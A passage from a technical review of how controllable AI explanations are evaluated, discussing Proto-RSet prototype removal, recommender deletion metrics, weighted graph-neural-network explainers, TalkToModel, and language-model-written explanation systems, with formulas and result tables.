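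Besides checking that the picture disappears, a proper test would check that the prototype's weight is zero in every later prediction and that no near-copy influences predictions in its place. An earlier study of ProtoPNet, the first well-known model of this type, found more than 200 prototypes that were identical or looked alike, so the second condition can't be assumed.

A prototype's picture can also mislead the user about what she is disabling. Nauta and Seifert cite an analysis of a bird classifier by Xu-Darme and colleagues, in which 35 per cent of the prototypes appeared to lie entirely outside the bird. When the pictures were drawn with a more precise method, the figure fell to 0.5 per cent. A user who trusted the first pictures and disabled every prototype that seemed to show the background would have removed many that were responding to the bird.

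Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, built a tool called Proto-RSet for removing prototypes in seconds. Earlier methods retrain the classifier with a penalty for using the unwanted prototypes. Proto-RSet instead calculates, in advance, an approximation of all the weight settings that perform nearly as well as the best one:

{w : loss(w) ≤ 1.1 × loss(w*)}

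The loss measures error on the training images, and w* is the best setting of the prototype weights. The settings that keep the loss within a chosen limit form an ellipsoid, or stretched sphere, in a space with one dimension for each prototype. To remove prototype j, the program picks new weights from the slice of the ellipsoid where wⱼ = 0. If that slice is empty, removing the prototype would push the loss over the limit, and the program reports this to the user. In one case, removing prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight of prototype 415, so the user changed more of the model's reasoning than the part she had selected.

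Donnelly and colleagues measured compliance separately from accuracy. They added up the absolute weights of all the prototypes that users had supposedly removed, so a total of zero means full compliance. Proto-RSet scored practically zero, as its design guarantees. Setting the weights to zero and changing nothing else did too, but this method lost accuracy as removals increased, while Proto-RSet did not. Retraining with a penalty left some weight on the removed prototypes, and the total grew with the number of removals.

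They then asked online participants to repair a classifier that they had deliberately corrupted. For 100 of 200 bird species, they had added a coloured square to every training photograph, with a different colour for each species, so the classifier could learn the colour instead of the bird. The photographs for checking its accuracy had no squares. The 31 participants in the analysis removed 81 prototypes each on average, and the researchers applied the same removals with three other methods:

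| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 |
| Retrain the weights with a penalty | 8.4 | −0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug, which retrains the network | 93.7 | +0.8 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to control in this table. Proto-RSet removed every prototype that the participants selected, and its accuracy fell slightly. ProtoPDebug had the highest average accuracy, with widely varying results, but it followed the participants' selections less closely. Using one participant's selections, Donnelly and colleagues found that 21 prototypes in ProtoPDebug's model still focused on coloured squares, compared with seven in Proto-RSet's, none of which the participant had selected. They report these counts as 6.3 per cent and 0.5 per cent of each model's prototypes, which makes the difference look larger than it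 was because ProtoPDebug's model had far fewer prototypes in total.

The remaining participants were also better at the task than the average user would be, because the researchers excluded 20 of the 51 people who completed it. Those 20 had found too few of the contaminated prototypes or removed too many from photographs without a square. Proto-RSet can guarantee that a removal takes effect, but users still have to recognise which prototypes to remove.

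In a second example, the researchers identified ten of the 21 prototypes in a skin lesion classifier as duplicates or as not focused on the lesion. After they removed nine, accuracy rose from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. Proto-RSet did not allow the tenth to be removed. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent, which they regard as confirmation that the restriction was correct.

Removing the prototype would have lowered accuracy, as Proto-RSet reported, but the prototype seemed to rely on the wrong thing. If the photographs contain a clue unrelated to the disease, a classifier may need that clue to do well on test photographs from the same collection. A dermatologist could therefore have good reason to insist on the removal. Glass-Box, the loan explainer, cannot give an answer when no true counterfactual fits the request. Proto-RSet rejects a change that would lower accuracy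 by more than its designers allow, and a user might set that limit differently.

*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a user study about improving a prototype instead of removing it. Participants first decided whether a prototype was inconsistent, for example because some of its image patches showed wings and others showed branches. If it was, they sorted the patches into two groups, and the system split the prototype accordingly. They then judged whether each new prototype was more consistent than the original. This procedure measures a change in the explanation by asking the people who requested it. None of the accuracy scores above can do this. A separate check of the classifier's predictions would be needed to find out how the split affected the model.

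### How much the user has to change

A control that works may still require too much of the user or have unwelcome side effects. *User-Controllable Recommendation via Counterfactual Retrospective and Prospective Explanations* (Tan, Ge and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure for each problem. Its system explains a recommendation by listing the past actions behind it. If the user deletes those actions from her history, the recommendation is supposed to disappear.

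Complexity of control = actions deleted / actions in the history

Accuracy of control = |vanished ∩ unwanted| / |vanished ∪ unwanted|

The second formula compares the items that disappear from the list with the items the user wanted to remove. Suppose the traveller has made 50 bookings and wants to remove one of the ten hotels on her list. On the site's instructions, she deletes two bookings, so the complexity is 2/50, or 4 per cent. The unwanted hotel disappears, but so does one she liked, so the accuracy is 1/2, or 50 per cent.

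The name "accuracy" is slightly misleading, because the measure reflects how many other items vanish along with the unwanted ones, not whether the promised effect occurs. The system offers an explanation only after running the recommender on the shortened history and confirming that the unwanted item is gone, so the promised effect always occurs in the experiments. With one unwanted item, the accuracy is 1 divided by the number of items that vanish.

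Tan and colleagues recommend a greedy search for finding the actions to delete. At each step it deletes the action that does most to lower the unwanted item's score while keeping the other scores high, and it stops when the item drops off the list. They compared it with deleting actions at random and with deleting those most similar to the unwanted item. The tests used the histories of 1,000 people from each of two datasets, film ratings and Yelp reviews, with a program making the deletions. These are the results for lists of ten items from one of their two recommenders, as percentages:

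| Method | Films: complexity | Films: accuracy | Yelp: complexity | Yelp: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 32.3 | 24.3 | 35.3 | 22.6 |
| Most similar actions | 13.3 | 33.3 | 17.2 | 33.3 |
| Greedy search | 4.7 | 48.0 | 7.9 | 49.5 |

Greedy search reduced the share of a person's film history that had to be deleted from about a third to less than a twentieth. An accuracy near 50 per cent means that a user who removed one item typically lost another. Accuracy was higher for shorter lists, at 77 and 79 per cent for three items. The other recommender required much larger deletions, of about 20 per cent of the Yelp histories.

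Both averages depend on which requests the system manages to answer. Averaging only over successes leaves out the people who got no control, and a system that answered only easy requests could look excellent. Tan and colleagues report that an alternative search method found a working explanation for only 47 to 82 per cent of recommendations, depending on the dataset, the recommender and the length of the list, but they don't report this rate for greedy search. Their formulas also don't account for what replaces a deleted item. If the traveller deletes a beach hotel and the site substitutes another beach hotel, the score can still be perfect.

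In these experiments, the user controls only the recommender's input, x, which she changes by editing her history. The recommender's parameters stay fixed, and she cannot ask for a different reason or offer to delete another booking instead. Her deletion does test the explanation's faithfulness, because she removes the actions the site cited as the basis for the recommendation, and the recommendation disappears. The same deletion might have a different effect if the site later retrained its recommender, but the experiments do not cover that case.

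The system can also warn a user that counting her latest action will add certain items to her future recommendations, and let her cancel that action. To estimate the benefit, Tan and colleagues simulated users who cancelled an action if none of the new recommendations were among the next 20 things they chose. On the film data, the share of these users whose held-back later choice appeared in the top ten rose from 20.0 to 21.0 per cent. With the other recommender, the share did not change on Yelp. When every user cancelled the latest action, the share fell from 22.7 to 19.1 per cent on the film data, so the benefit depends on cancelling the right actions. The simulation chose which actions to cancel by consulting users' actual future choices, which a real person would have to guess.

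## Weights on a graph explanation: measuring what each setting changes

When a traveller rejects the word "pool" or deletes two bookings, a program can check whether the explanation complied. A slider is harder to check because moving it towards "simpler" doesn't specify a particular explanation, so there is no compliance rate to calculate. For *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026) instead built an explainer with three adjustable weights, ran it with many combinations of them, and calculated how much of the variation in the explanations the weights accounted for.

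### Explaining a prediction about a molecule

Graph neural networks make predictions about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. In a molecule, the points are atoms and the lines are chemical bonds. The network starts with a list of numbers describing each atom and repeatedly updates each list using those of the neighbouring atoms. The classifiers in this study make three rounds of updates, so each final list reflects atoms up to three bonds away. They then add the lists together and predict from the total, which doesn't show which atoms mattered.

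One of the test datasets, MUTAG, contains 188 molecules. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MUTAG* describes the task as predicting whether nitroaromatic compounds cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. An explanation is a connected piece of the molecule meant to account for the prediction, perhaps a carbon ring with a nitro group attached. A budget, B, limits the number of bonds in the piece.

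The user sets a weight for each of three qualities, and the program looks for the piece with the highest total:

score = w_f × fidelity + w_i × interpretability + w_s × stability

The weights add up to 1. By default, fidelity gets 0.833 and the others get 0.083 each. In the notation e(f(x), u), the weights are u, and changing them does not change the classifier f.

Fidelity is a measure of faithfulness. The program runs the classifier on the whole molecule, on the explanation alone, and on what remains when the explanation is gone. Suppose these give the predicted class probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30:

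effect of removing the explanation = |0.90 − 0.30| = 0.60

agreement of the explanation alone = 1 − |0.90 − 0.85| = 0.95

Fidelity is the harmonic mean of the two, with 0.01 added to each to avoid dividing by zero:

fidelity = 1 / (0.5/0.61 + 0.5/0.96) ≈ 0.75

The harmonic mean is low when an explanation does badly on either test. If removing the piece had left the probability at 0.90, fidelity would have been only 0.02, even though the piece works well alone. Both tests are established. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) calls them Fidelity+ and Fidelity−.

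They can still go wrong, partly because a graph with parts removed may be unlike any in the classifier's training data. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) checks the removal test on graphs with a known correct explanation. In one comparison on BA-2Motif, a synthetic dataset that Verma and colleagues also use, explanations missing half of the correct edges scored highest.

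Interpretability depends on a library of familiar shapes, called motifs, which the user supplies. For MUTAG, these are functional groups and rings. A small neural network estimates how fully the explanation contains each motif, and the program weights the match by how much more common the motif is in the predicted class than in the other class:

interpretability = Σ match × (frequency in predicted class − frequency in other class)

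An explanation therefore scores well if it contains shapes that a chemist already associates with the prediction. This measures plausibility, and the classifier may have ignored those shapes. A user who shifts weight from fidelity to interpretability is asking for a more familiar explanation, even if it describes the classifier less accurately.

An explanation is stable if slightly altered copies of the molecule get similar explanations. This definition is circular, because the explanation of each copy would have to be stable too. Verma and colleagues avoid this by searching in two stages. The first stage ignores stability and looks for the piece of the molecule with the best mix of fidelity and interpretability. The program builds this piece atom by atom, trying out possible continuations before choosing one. It does this for the original molecule and for ten altered copies, chosen from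 25 candidates for their similarity to the original. The second stage searches the original molecule again, and a piece now scores higher if it resembles the eleven explanations from the first stage.

Fidelity and interpretability are measured in different units, so the researchers divide each by a constant to bring them closer in scale. They report that at the default ten-to-one weighting, fidelity still contributes 24 times as much as interpretability to the score on MUTAG and 61 times as much on BA-2Motif. (The averages in their table imply about 32 times for MUTAG.) A user who chose ten to one because she considered fidelity ten times as important would get a score that favors fidelity much more than she intended.

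### Sweeping the weights

To test the controls, Verma and colleagues fixed the budget at ten edges and sampled weights from across the whole range. They expressed the balance between fidelity and interpretability as a ratio:

ρ = w_f / (w_f + w_i)

At 0 the program ignores fidelity, at 1 it ignores interpretability, and the default is 0.91. For each outcome, the researchers fitted the straight line that best predicted it from ρ and calculated R², the share of the variance that the line explains:

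R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

An R² of 1 means the setting predicts the outcome exactly, and 0 means the line predicts no better than the average. They then added the stability weight to the prediction and recorded how much R² rose. They did all this with two measures of graph similarity, one based on a trained network and one on a fixed formula.

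| Outcome (similarity measure) | MUTAG: ratio alone | MUTAG: added by stability weight | BA-2Motif: ratio alone | BA-2Motif: added by stability weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (trained) | 0.765 | 0.018 | 0.259 | 0.199 |
| Fidelity (fixed) | 0.718 | 0.056 | 0.342 | 0.102 |
| Interpretability (trained) | 0.922 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.135 |
| Interpretability (fixed) | 0.946 | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.084 |
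| Stability (trained) | 0.678 | 0.004 | 0.646 | 0.000 |
| Stability (fixed) | 0.919 | 0.026 | 0.656 | 0.106 |

On MUTAG, the ratio alone explains 68 to 95 per cent of the variance. Raising it increases fidelity and lowers interpretability, as it should.

In a separate scan of the slider, with the stability weight fixed at one third, raising ρ to about 0.27 improved fidelity without reducing interpretability. Between 0.27 and 0.64, fidelity kept improving but interpretability fell. Beyond 0.64, fidelity stopped improving and interpretability kept falling. The default of 0.91 is well above that point, so many users could probably lower it and get more familiar explanations with almost no loss of fidelity. Another comparison is consistent with this. When the researchers set the interpretability weight to zero, with a budget of 12, fidelity changed by less than 0.01, which is within the normal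 variation between repeated runs.

The stability weight has almost no effect on MUTAG, adding at most 0.056 to R². Verma and colleagues attribute this to a strong correlation between fidelity and stability on this dataset. Some of the correlation is built in, because an explanation gets a higher stability score for resembling first-stage explanations that scored well on the other two qualities.

The stability weight also adds the most computing time. Explaining a MUTAG molecule took about 16 seconds on average, and the altered copies and the second search took 15 of those. A user could probably skip stability on this dataset and get a similar explanation in little more than a second, which would make it much easier to experiment with the slider.

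Users may not notice that a setting is inert. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 762 people, some of whom received a social media feed that had a "popularity" slider but showed posts at random. Using the slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8 to 12 per cent. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of what evaluators would want if they relied on users to report useless settings.

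### When the goals coincide

BA-2Motif consists of 1,000 artificial graphs, each containing one of two planted shapes, a cycle or a "house", which determines the correct label. The motif library contains only those two shapes, so the most recognisable piece of the graph is also the piece needed to classify it. Fidelity and interpretability therefore favour the same explanation, and changing the balance between them has little effect. The ratio between them explains under 35 per cent of the variance in fidelity and under 4 per cent in interpretability. MUTAG's library has twenty distinct motifs that are only loosely associated with the classifier's decisions, so the two goals compete on that dataset.

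Users might still be satisfied with the results on BA-2Motif despite the low R². In repeated runs at the default weights and a budget of ten edges, fidelity averaged 0.92 or 0.94, depending on the similarity measure, which left little room for improvement. The search was also noisier, with a standard deviation in fidelity between runs of 0.05 to 0.06, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 on MUTAG. When the weights have little effect, this random variation makes up more of the total variation, and R² falls. A low R² alone therefore doesn't show whether a slider is broken or the user doesn't need it.

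The stability weight seems more important here, and Verma and colleagues say it has significant influence on this dataset. With the trained similarity measure, it adds 0.199 to the prediction of fidelity and 0.135 to the prediction of interpretability, but nothing to the prediction of stability. The researchers also report that interpretability broadly falls as this weight rises, because the second search blends several first-stage explanations. A user who raised the weight to get more stable explanations might therefore get less interpretable ones that were no more stable. With the fixed formula, the weight does add 0.106 to the prediction of stability.

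The edge budget, which the sweep held constant, has a much clearer effect. On BA-2Motif, with the trained measure, raising the budget from eight to ten edges increased average fidelity from 0.50 to 0.92 and interpretability from 0.18 to 1.93. The researchers attribute this to whether an explanation has room for the planted shape. On MUTAG, fidelity rose more gradually, from 0.29 with six edges to 0.53 with twelve. The budget is probably the best setting to start with when trying to influence these explanations.

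Users can also control an explanation by choosing motifs, but this choice, like an inert weight, can have little effect. On a third dataset, BAMultiShapes, the program counts every way of fitting a star shape into a graph. As a result, when it explains one of the two classes, stars get a weight of about −3,238, while houses get 0.3 and wheels 2.1. A user interested in houses could add them to the library and see almost no change in the score.

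### What a high R² can hide

The sweep covered 20 runs on MUTAG and 60 on BA-2Motif for each similarity measure, so the estimates are rough. Using the trained measure, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio's share of the variance in MUTAG stability is 0.43 to 0.84. For BA-2Motif fidelity it is 0.09 to 0.48. The gap in interpretability between the datasets is too large to be due to sampling error, but the smaller differences in the table deserve little attention.

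The straight-line fits can also miss a setting's effect. If fidelity were 1 at both ends of the slider and 0 in the middle, the best line would be flat and R² would be 0, even though the setting completely determined fidelity. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) uses a better method from machine-learning tuning, functional ANOVA, which fits a random forest (a large set of decision trees) to the results and divides the variance among the settings and their combinations. It can detect curved responses and settings that matter only together. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) describes this as a standard analysis, so Verma and colleagues could have applied it to the same sweep, ideally with more runs.

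R² also ignores the size and direction of a change. A slider that moved fidelity steadily from 0.500 to 0.502 would have an R² of 1, and so would a slider that steadily lowered fidelity when it was meant to raise it.

Measuring the size and direction of a change requires a target. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) sets targets for language models that rewrite text, such as making a passage more formal without changing its length. The paper measures the distance between the requested and actual results, then separates it into miscalibration (going too far or not far enough in the requested direction) and side effects (changes in other directions).

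Suppose our chemist wants interpretability to rise by 0.2 with no change in fidelity. She moves the slider, interpretability rises by 0.1, and fidelity falls by 0.1. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.2 = 0.50, because she got half of what she asked for. The side-effect score is the unwanted change divided by the total movement, 0.1/0.14, or about 0.71. In Chang and colleagues' main test of 2,048 rewriting requests, even the best model had a median side-effect score of 0.72. A setting can have both a high side-effect score and a very high R², since a slider that always lowers fidelity by the same amount is perfectly predictable.

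### Explanations that no weights can reach

A weighted sum also makes some explanations unavailable at every setting. Suppose the search has three candidates, scored on a common scale:

| Explanation | Fidelity | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With equal weights, A and C score 0.50 and B scores 0.45. More weight on fidelity favors A and more weight on interpretability favors C, so B never has the highest score. A user moving the slider from interpretability to fidelity would see C, then a sudden switch to A halfway along, and would never learn that B existed as a compromise.

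*ParetoChat* (2026) uses the term "unsupported" for options like B, which no alternative beats on every goal but which no set of weights selects. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) notes that weighted sums tend to favour extremes and find only the ends of the curve when the best trade-offs form a concave one. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states that weights can reach every best trade-off if the achievable results, together with everything worse than them, form a convex set. This condition may not hold when the options are separate pieces of a molecule.

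Verma and colleagues acknowledge the limitation but don't estimate how many explanations it affects. For a small molecule, someone could list every connected piece within the budget, find those that no other piece beats on all three qualities, and count how many the weights can select.

It helps to know whether a bad result is the fault of the system's range or of its controls. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, divide a user's shortfall into two parts:

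shortfall = (best possible − best the system can produce) + (best the system can produce − what the user gets)

They call these the producibility gap and the steerability gap. If the chemist judges an explanation by the lower of its two scores, B is worth 0.45 to her and the others 0.10. The whole shortfall of 0.35 is then a producibility gap, so practising with the slider won't reduce it. If she cares only about fidelity and ends up with C, she has a steerability gap of 0.80, which she could close by moving the slider.

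As Verma and colleagues mention, one remedy is to let the user set a minimum. A request for the most faithful explanation with an interpretability of at least 0.40 would select B. A program can also check this request, so an evaluator could again calculate a compliance rate.

Another approach is to drop the weights and let users choose from several explanations. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes giving users a set of explanations in which none is better than another on both accuracy and ease of understanding. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, also reject a single weight for graph explanations, partly because users would find it hard to specify. They also draw on a study in which ten people rated ten explanations. Participants were more willing to accept an explanation that reproduced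 the network's prediction well, and acceptance was highest when removing part of the explanation also changed the prediction substantially. Liu and colleagues conclude that giving up one of these qualities for the other is undesirable. Ten people are too few to settle this, but Verma and colleagues have no evidence from users for the opposite view.

### Whether a tuning parameter counts as control

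Nauta and colleagues would probably not count this study as measuring control, because they exclude tuning parameters. There is a good case for excluding them, since many explanation methods have settings that a developer can adjust, and counting every setting would make controllability almost meaningless.

Sweeping the weights is also a routine experiment. *Comparables XAI* (2026), which explains predictions such as house prices by comparing them with similar examples, varies four weights and finds that higher values generally make explanations easier to follow but less faithful. It reports this as a sensitivity analysis and makes no claim about user control. If the sweep on MUTAG measures control, then this one does too, as do many others that researchers ran only to choose a default.

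A weight is also a poor way to express an objection. A chemist who thinks the explanation has singled out the wrong ring can't tell the program that, and can only change the balance between three abstract qualities and see whether the ring disappears.

But some controls that everyone would accept are also tuning parameters, such as the word bars in the email sorter EluciDebug. They are controls because a user can reach them, see what they represent and use them for her own purpose. Verma and colleagues make part of this argument when they say that earlier methods fix the weights in advance while theirs lets the practitioner choose them. It would also be strange to call a conversational explainer controllable because of one good example, but not a slider whose effects somebody has measured.

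The second argument seems stronger to the extent that users can set the weights and predict the effect. On that basis, it is reasonable to call the ratio on MUTAG a control, but there is almost no reason to call the stability weight on the same dataset one. The sweep tested the software without any chemists taking part, so it can't establish whether a person who wants a certain kind of explanation would know which way to move the slider, or how far.

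A test by Vafa and colleagues would suit this system. They showed people an image that a model had produced and asked them to recreate it by prompting the same model, so the goal was always achievable. Across ten image models, other people judged 60 per cent of the attempts unsatisfactory. Here, one could generate an explanation, hide the weights that produced it, and ask a chemist to reproduce it with the sliders. If she couldn't, the setting would still be a tuning parameter with a measurable effect, but it would be hard to say that she controlled the explanation.

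## Asking for explanations in conversation

The chemist can't use a slider to ask about a particular ring, but she could type a question if the system can interpret it and compute an answer. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built such a system for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. They measured how often it interpreted questions correctly and whether people could use it to find answers.

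### From a question to an operation

TalkToModel does not let a language model compose the answer. It uses one to translate the question into a short program, runs the program, and puts the results into prewritten sentences. The program combines operations from a fixed list, which can select part of the data, alter a feature, rank features by importance or find counterfactuals. If a doctor asks a diabetes model how important body mass index (BMI) is for people over thirty, the translation is roughly:

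filter(age > 30) and important(BMI)

TalkToModel then selects those patients, calculates how much each feature matters to the model's predictions for them, and reports BMI's average rank. In the paper's example, that rank was 2.86 out of eight features. The doctor can then ask which features matter more "for these people", because another operation retrieves the filter from her previous question.

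To train the translator, Slack and colleagues wrote question templates with matching programs. The software fills in feature names from the user's dataset to produce 20,000 to 40,000 examples. As the translator generates a program, the software blocks any word that would break the language's grammar. A misunderstood question therefore tends to produce an answer to a different question instead of an error message. The prewritten replies restate conditions such as "age greater than 30", so an attentive user can notice if one is missing.

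For questions about feature importance, TalkToModel also tries to choose a faithful explanation. It runs SHAP and four versions of LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case. It then slightly disturbs the features each method ranked highest and records how far the prediction moves:

faithfulness = Σ average change in prediction when the top k features are disturbed

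The sum runs from k = 1 to half the number of features, and TalkToModel selects the method with the highest score. But the best of the five explanations may still be poor, and Slack and colleagues do not report the selected methods' scores. A user can also ask for a specific method, which TalkToModel will use even if another scored higher.

### Scoring the translation

The researchers wrote 50 questions with correct programs for each of three datasets, on diabetes, credit risk and criminal reoffending. Crowd workers reworded every question eight times. After discarding rewordings that changed the meaning, the researchers had 190, 200 and 146 test questions. A translation counted as correct only if it matched the reference program exactly:

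translation accuracy = programs identical to the reference / questions

They compared T5, a language model trained on the generated examples, with GPT-J, a larger model given only a few examples in its prompt. As a baseline, they copied the program of the most similar training question. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Translator | Diabetes | Credit | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar training question | 8.4 | 16.5 | 21.9 |
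| GPT-J, best result | 44.7 | 40.0 | 42.5 |
| T5 Large | 76.8 | 63.5 | 66.4 |
| T5 Large, familiar program structures | 84.4 | 74.6 | 76.9 |
| T5 Large, new program structures | 51.2 | 44.6 | 24.1 |

Slack and colleagues call this a high degree of accuracy, which seems generous because T5 Large mistranslated between 23 and 37 per cent of the questions. It did worst on questions that required a new combination of operations, where free language should have the greatest advantage over a menu. Today's language models would probably translate much better.

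Translation accuracy is a compliance rate measured on the program that produces an explanation, whereas such rates are usually measured on the finished explanation, as with the feedback satisfaction ratio. Because TalkToModel's replies are templates, a correct program should guarantee a reply on the requested subject.

The measure can be too strict, since two programs might list the same conditions in a different order and give the same answer. It is also too lenient in one respect, because the researchers wrote the original questions to fit the available operations and so included no requests that TalkToModel cannot fulfil. They separately checked 31 typical questions from interviews with designers of AI products and judged that the grammar could express 30 of them.

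Even a perfect translation score would show only that the system ran the explanation the user asked for. If LIME misjudges the importance of BMI, a correctly translated request still returns the wrong rank. The score also doesn't show whether the user understood the reply.

### Against a dashboard

The user study comes closer to testing understanding. Slack and colleagues recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all of whom had no machine-learning experience, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each participant used TalkToModel to answer five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, and explainerdashboard, a popular point-and-click tool, to answer five similar ones. One question asked whether glucose mattered more than age to the prediction for a particular patient. Participants could answer "Could not determine".

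| Result (per cent) | Healthcare workers: dashboard | Healthcare workers: TalkToModel | Professionals: dashboard | Professionals: TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7 | 86.2 | 73.8 | 93.9 |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1 | 91.8 | 62.5 | 100.0 |
| Correct, of all questions | 49 | 79 | 46 | 94 |

The last row, which multiplies the two above it, is the fairest comparison because people can't raise it by skipping hard questions. Participants were also faster with TalkToModel, taking a median of 76 seconds per question against 159 with the dashboard. Among healthcare workers, 73 per cent said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future, compared with 54 per cent of the professionals. One professional preferred to look at the data and reach a conclusion without help.

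These results are good evidence that people could get the analysis they needed. Much of the advantage over the dashboard came from easier navigation. Users made nearly half of their dashboard mistakes on two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer these, they had to find the right tab, select the patient and sort the features.

For questions about importance, however, the correct answer is whatever the explanation method reports, so a participant could be marked correct for accurately reading an unfaithful explanation. Slack and colleagues did not ask participants to predict what the model would do with a new patient, which would have been a better test of understanding. They also set all the questions, so the study doesn't show how well TalkToModel works for people who ask their own.

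They report that TalkToModel failed to follow the conversation in only six of more than 1,000 messages. They don't say how many of the other messages it translated correctly, and participants could rephrase a question that went wrong, so its translation accuracy may have been below 99 per cent. The failures typically involved requests for elaboration, such as "more description". TalkToModel lets users choose the subject of an explanation, but they have little control over the form because the replies are prewritten.

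### A planner that chooses the scope

Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, use language models both to interpret the question and to write the reply. The "control" in their title refers to the control of machines. XCF explains the decisions of a controller, a program that sets, for example, how fast a robot's wheels turn.

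The user describes what she wants to know, and a language model called the planner classifies her request as being about one situation, a group of situations or the controller's behaviour in general. XCF then fits a simpler model to the controller over that range and extracts from it a score for each input and a set of IF-THEN rules. A second language model turns these into a report.

Yin and colleagues tested five small language models as planners on 1,000 generated requests. Two chose the right scope every time, and the worst did so in 94.5 per cent of cases. All the mistakes were on requests about groups of situations, which some planners treated as several separate situations. This task is much easier than TalkToModel's because the planner has only three options, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. If the planner never returns a valid choice, XCF explains the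 controller's general behaviour, so the user gets an explanation even when the planner has failed to interpret her request.

The researchers also measured faithfulness, using a robot that steers around obstacles. They calculated the correlation between each input's score and its approximate effect on the controller's output. Across four obstacle layouts, XCF averaged between 0.61 and 0.67, SHAP between 0.54 and 0.59, and LIME between 0.45 and 0.52.

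Neither measurement covers the text that the language model writes. Yin and colleagues only illustrate these reports, in what they call a simulated user experiment, which follows an imaginary engineer through a series of explanations. In one example, GPT-5.2 describes a controller that balances a pendulum on a cart. Its statement that the force grows as the pendulum leans further to the negative side matches the rules, which give forces of about −16,000, −18,600 and −21,300 for a pendulum swinging in that direction. GPT-5.2 also writes that the controller opposes the pendulum's motion, which may well be true, but the rules shown only link a negative velocity to a negative force. A user reading the report could not tell which statements came from the explanation and which the language model had added.

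### Rewriting an explanation for its reader

People tend to like explanations written by language models. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which general users found a written account more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93 per cent of cases. This result measures plausibility, and more recent studies also check whether the text matches the explanation it is supposed to convey.

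Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026), in *PONTE*, built a system with four style settings between 0 and 1: how technical the text is, how long, how deeply it analyses the prediction, and how much it advises the reader on what to do. A user comments in ordinary language, and a language model converts the comment into a requested change between −1 and 1 for each setting:

new setting = old setting + 0.2 × requested change

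If the technical setting is at 0.8 and the user asks for something much simpler, the setting can fall only to 0.6. Reaching 0 would take at least three more comments, however emphatic the first one was.

PONTE then writes a draft and checks that its numbers match the explainer's, that it mentions every feature the counterfactual changes, and that a language model judges its style to be close to the settings. If a draft fails, PONTE tries again, up to ten times. In tests on diabetes and loan predictions with two language models, 96 to 99 per cent of first drafts had the right numbers, but only 39 to 97 per cent had the right style. With the checks on, 100 per cent had the right numbers and 94 to 99 per cent had the right style. The first-draft figures are a better measure of how well language models follow a style request, because a program that retries until it passes a test will naturally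 do well on it.

As an independent check, seventeen people rated the style of finished texts as low, medium or high on each setting. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the target, their ratings scored 0.86 for technical level, 0.78 for length, 0.73 for advice and 0.69 for depth. If the three target levels were equally common, someone who always answered "medium" would score 0.67, so the control over depth may be weak. Still, the ratings followed the targets overall, with a rank correlation above 0.80.

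Checking that an explanation states the right numbers is a weak test of its fidelity. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found that language models stated at least 90 per cent of feature values correctly on every dataset, but made more mistakes about whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. On German credit data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour. It sounds like a disadvantage, and models often described it as one. PONTE's numerical check, as Vineis and colleagues describe it, would not catch a sentence with the right number but the wrong direction.

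Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, did check direction. Their system, XstrAI, rewrites SHAP explanations of diabetes and stroke predictions for patients, clinicians or data scientists. One language model plans the text, another writes it, and a third reviews it and can request up to two revisions. To measure audience fit, the researchers compared each sentence with research papers and public health articles, then checked whether the text as a whole most resembled writing for its intended readers. A separate language model extracted the direction and order of the features so that they could be compared with SHAP's. These are the results for the patient versions, alongside two simpler systems whose prompts just named the audience:

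| System | Audience fit, stroke | Audience fit, diabetes | Direction agrees with SHAP | Order agrees with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, Gemma | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.991 | 0.891 |
| Simple prompt, Qwen | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.992 | 0.961 |
| XstrAI | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.698 | 0.789 |

XstrAI's patient texts fit their audience far better but agreed less with the evidence. The clinician and data scientist versions did not have this problem and had direction scores of 1.000. Fidelity therefore depended on the requested form and was lowest for patients, who are the least able of the three groups to notice an error.

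Part of the loss was deliberate. XstrAI moves features that a patient can change, such as body mass index, towards the front, which explains the difference in order but not the difference in direction. Some texts may have been vague about direction, which is less serious than reversing it, but the score doesn't separate the two. Reversals did occur in drafts. The reviewer rejected one draft that listed high blood pressure among the reasons for a positive stroke prediction when SHAP showed that it had lowered the model's score.

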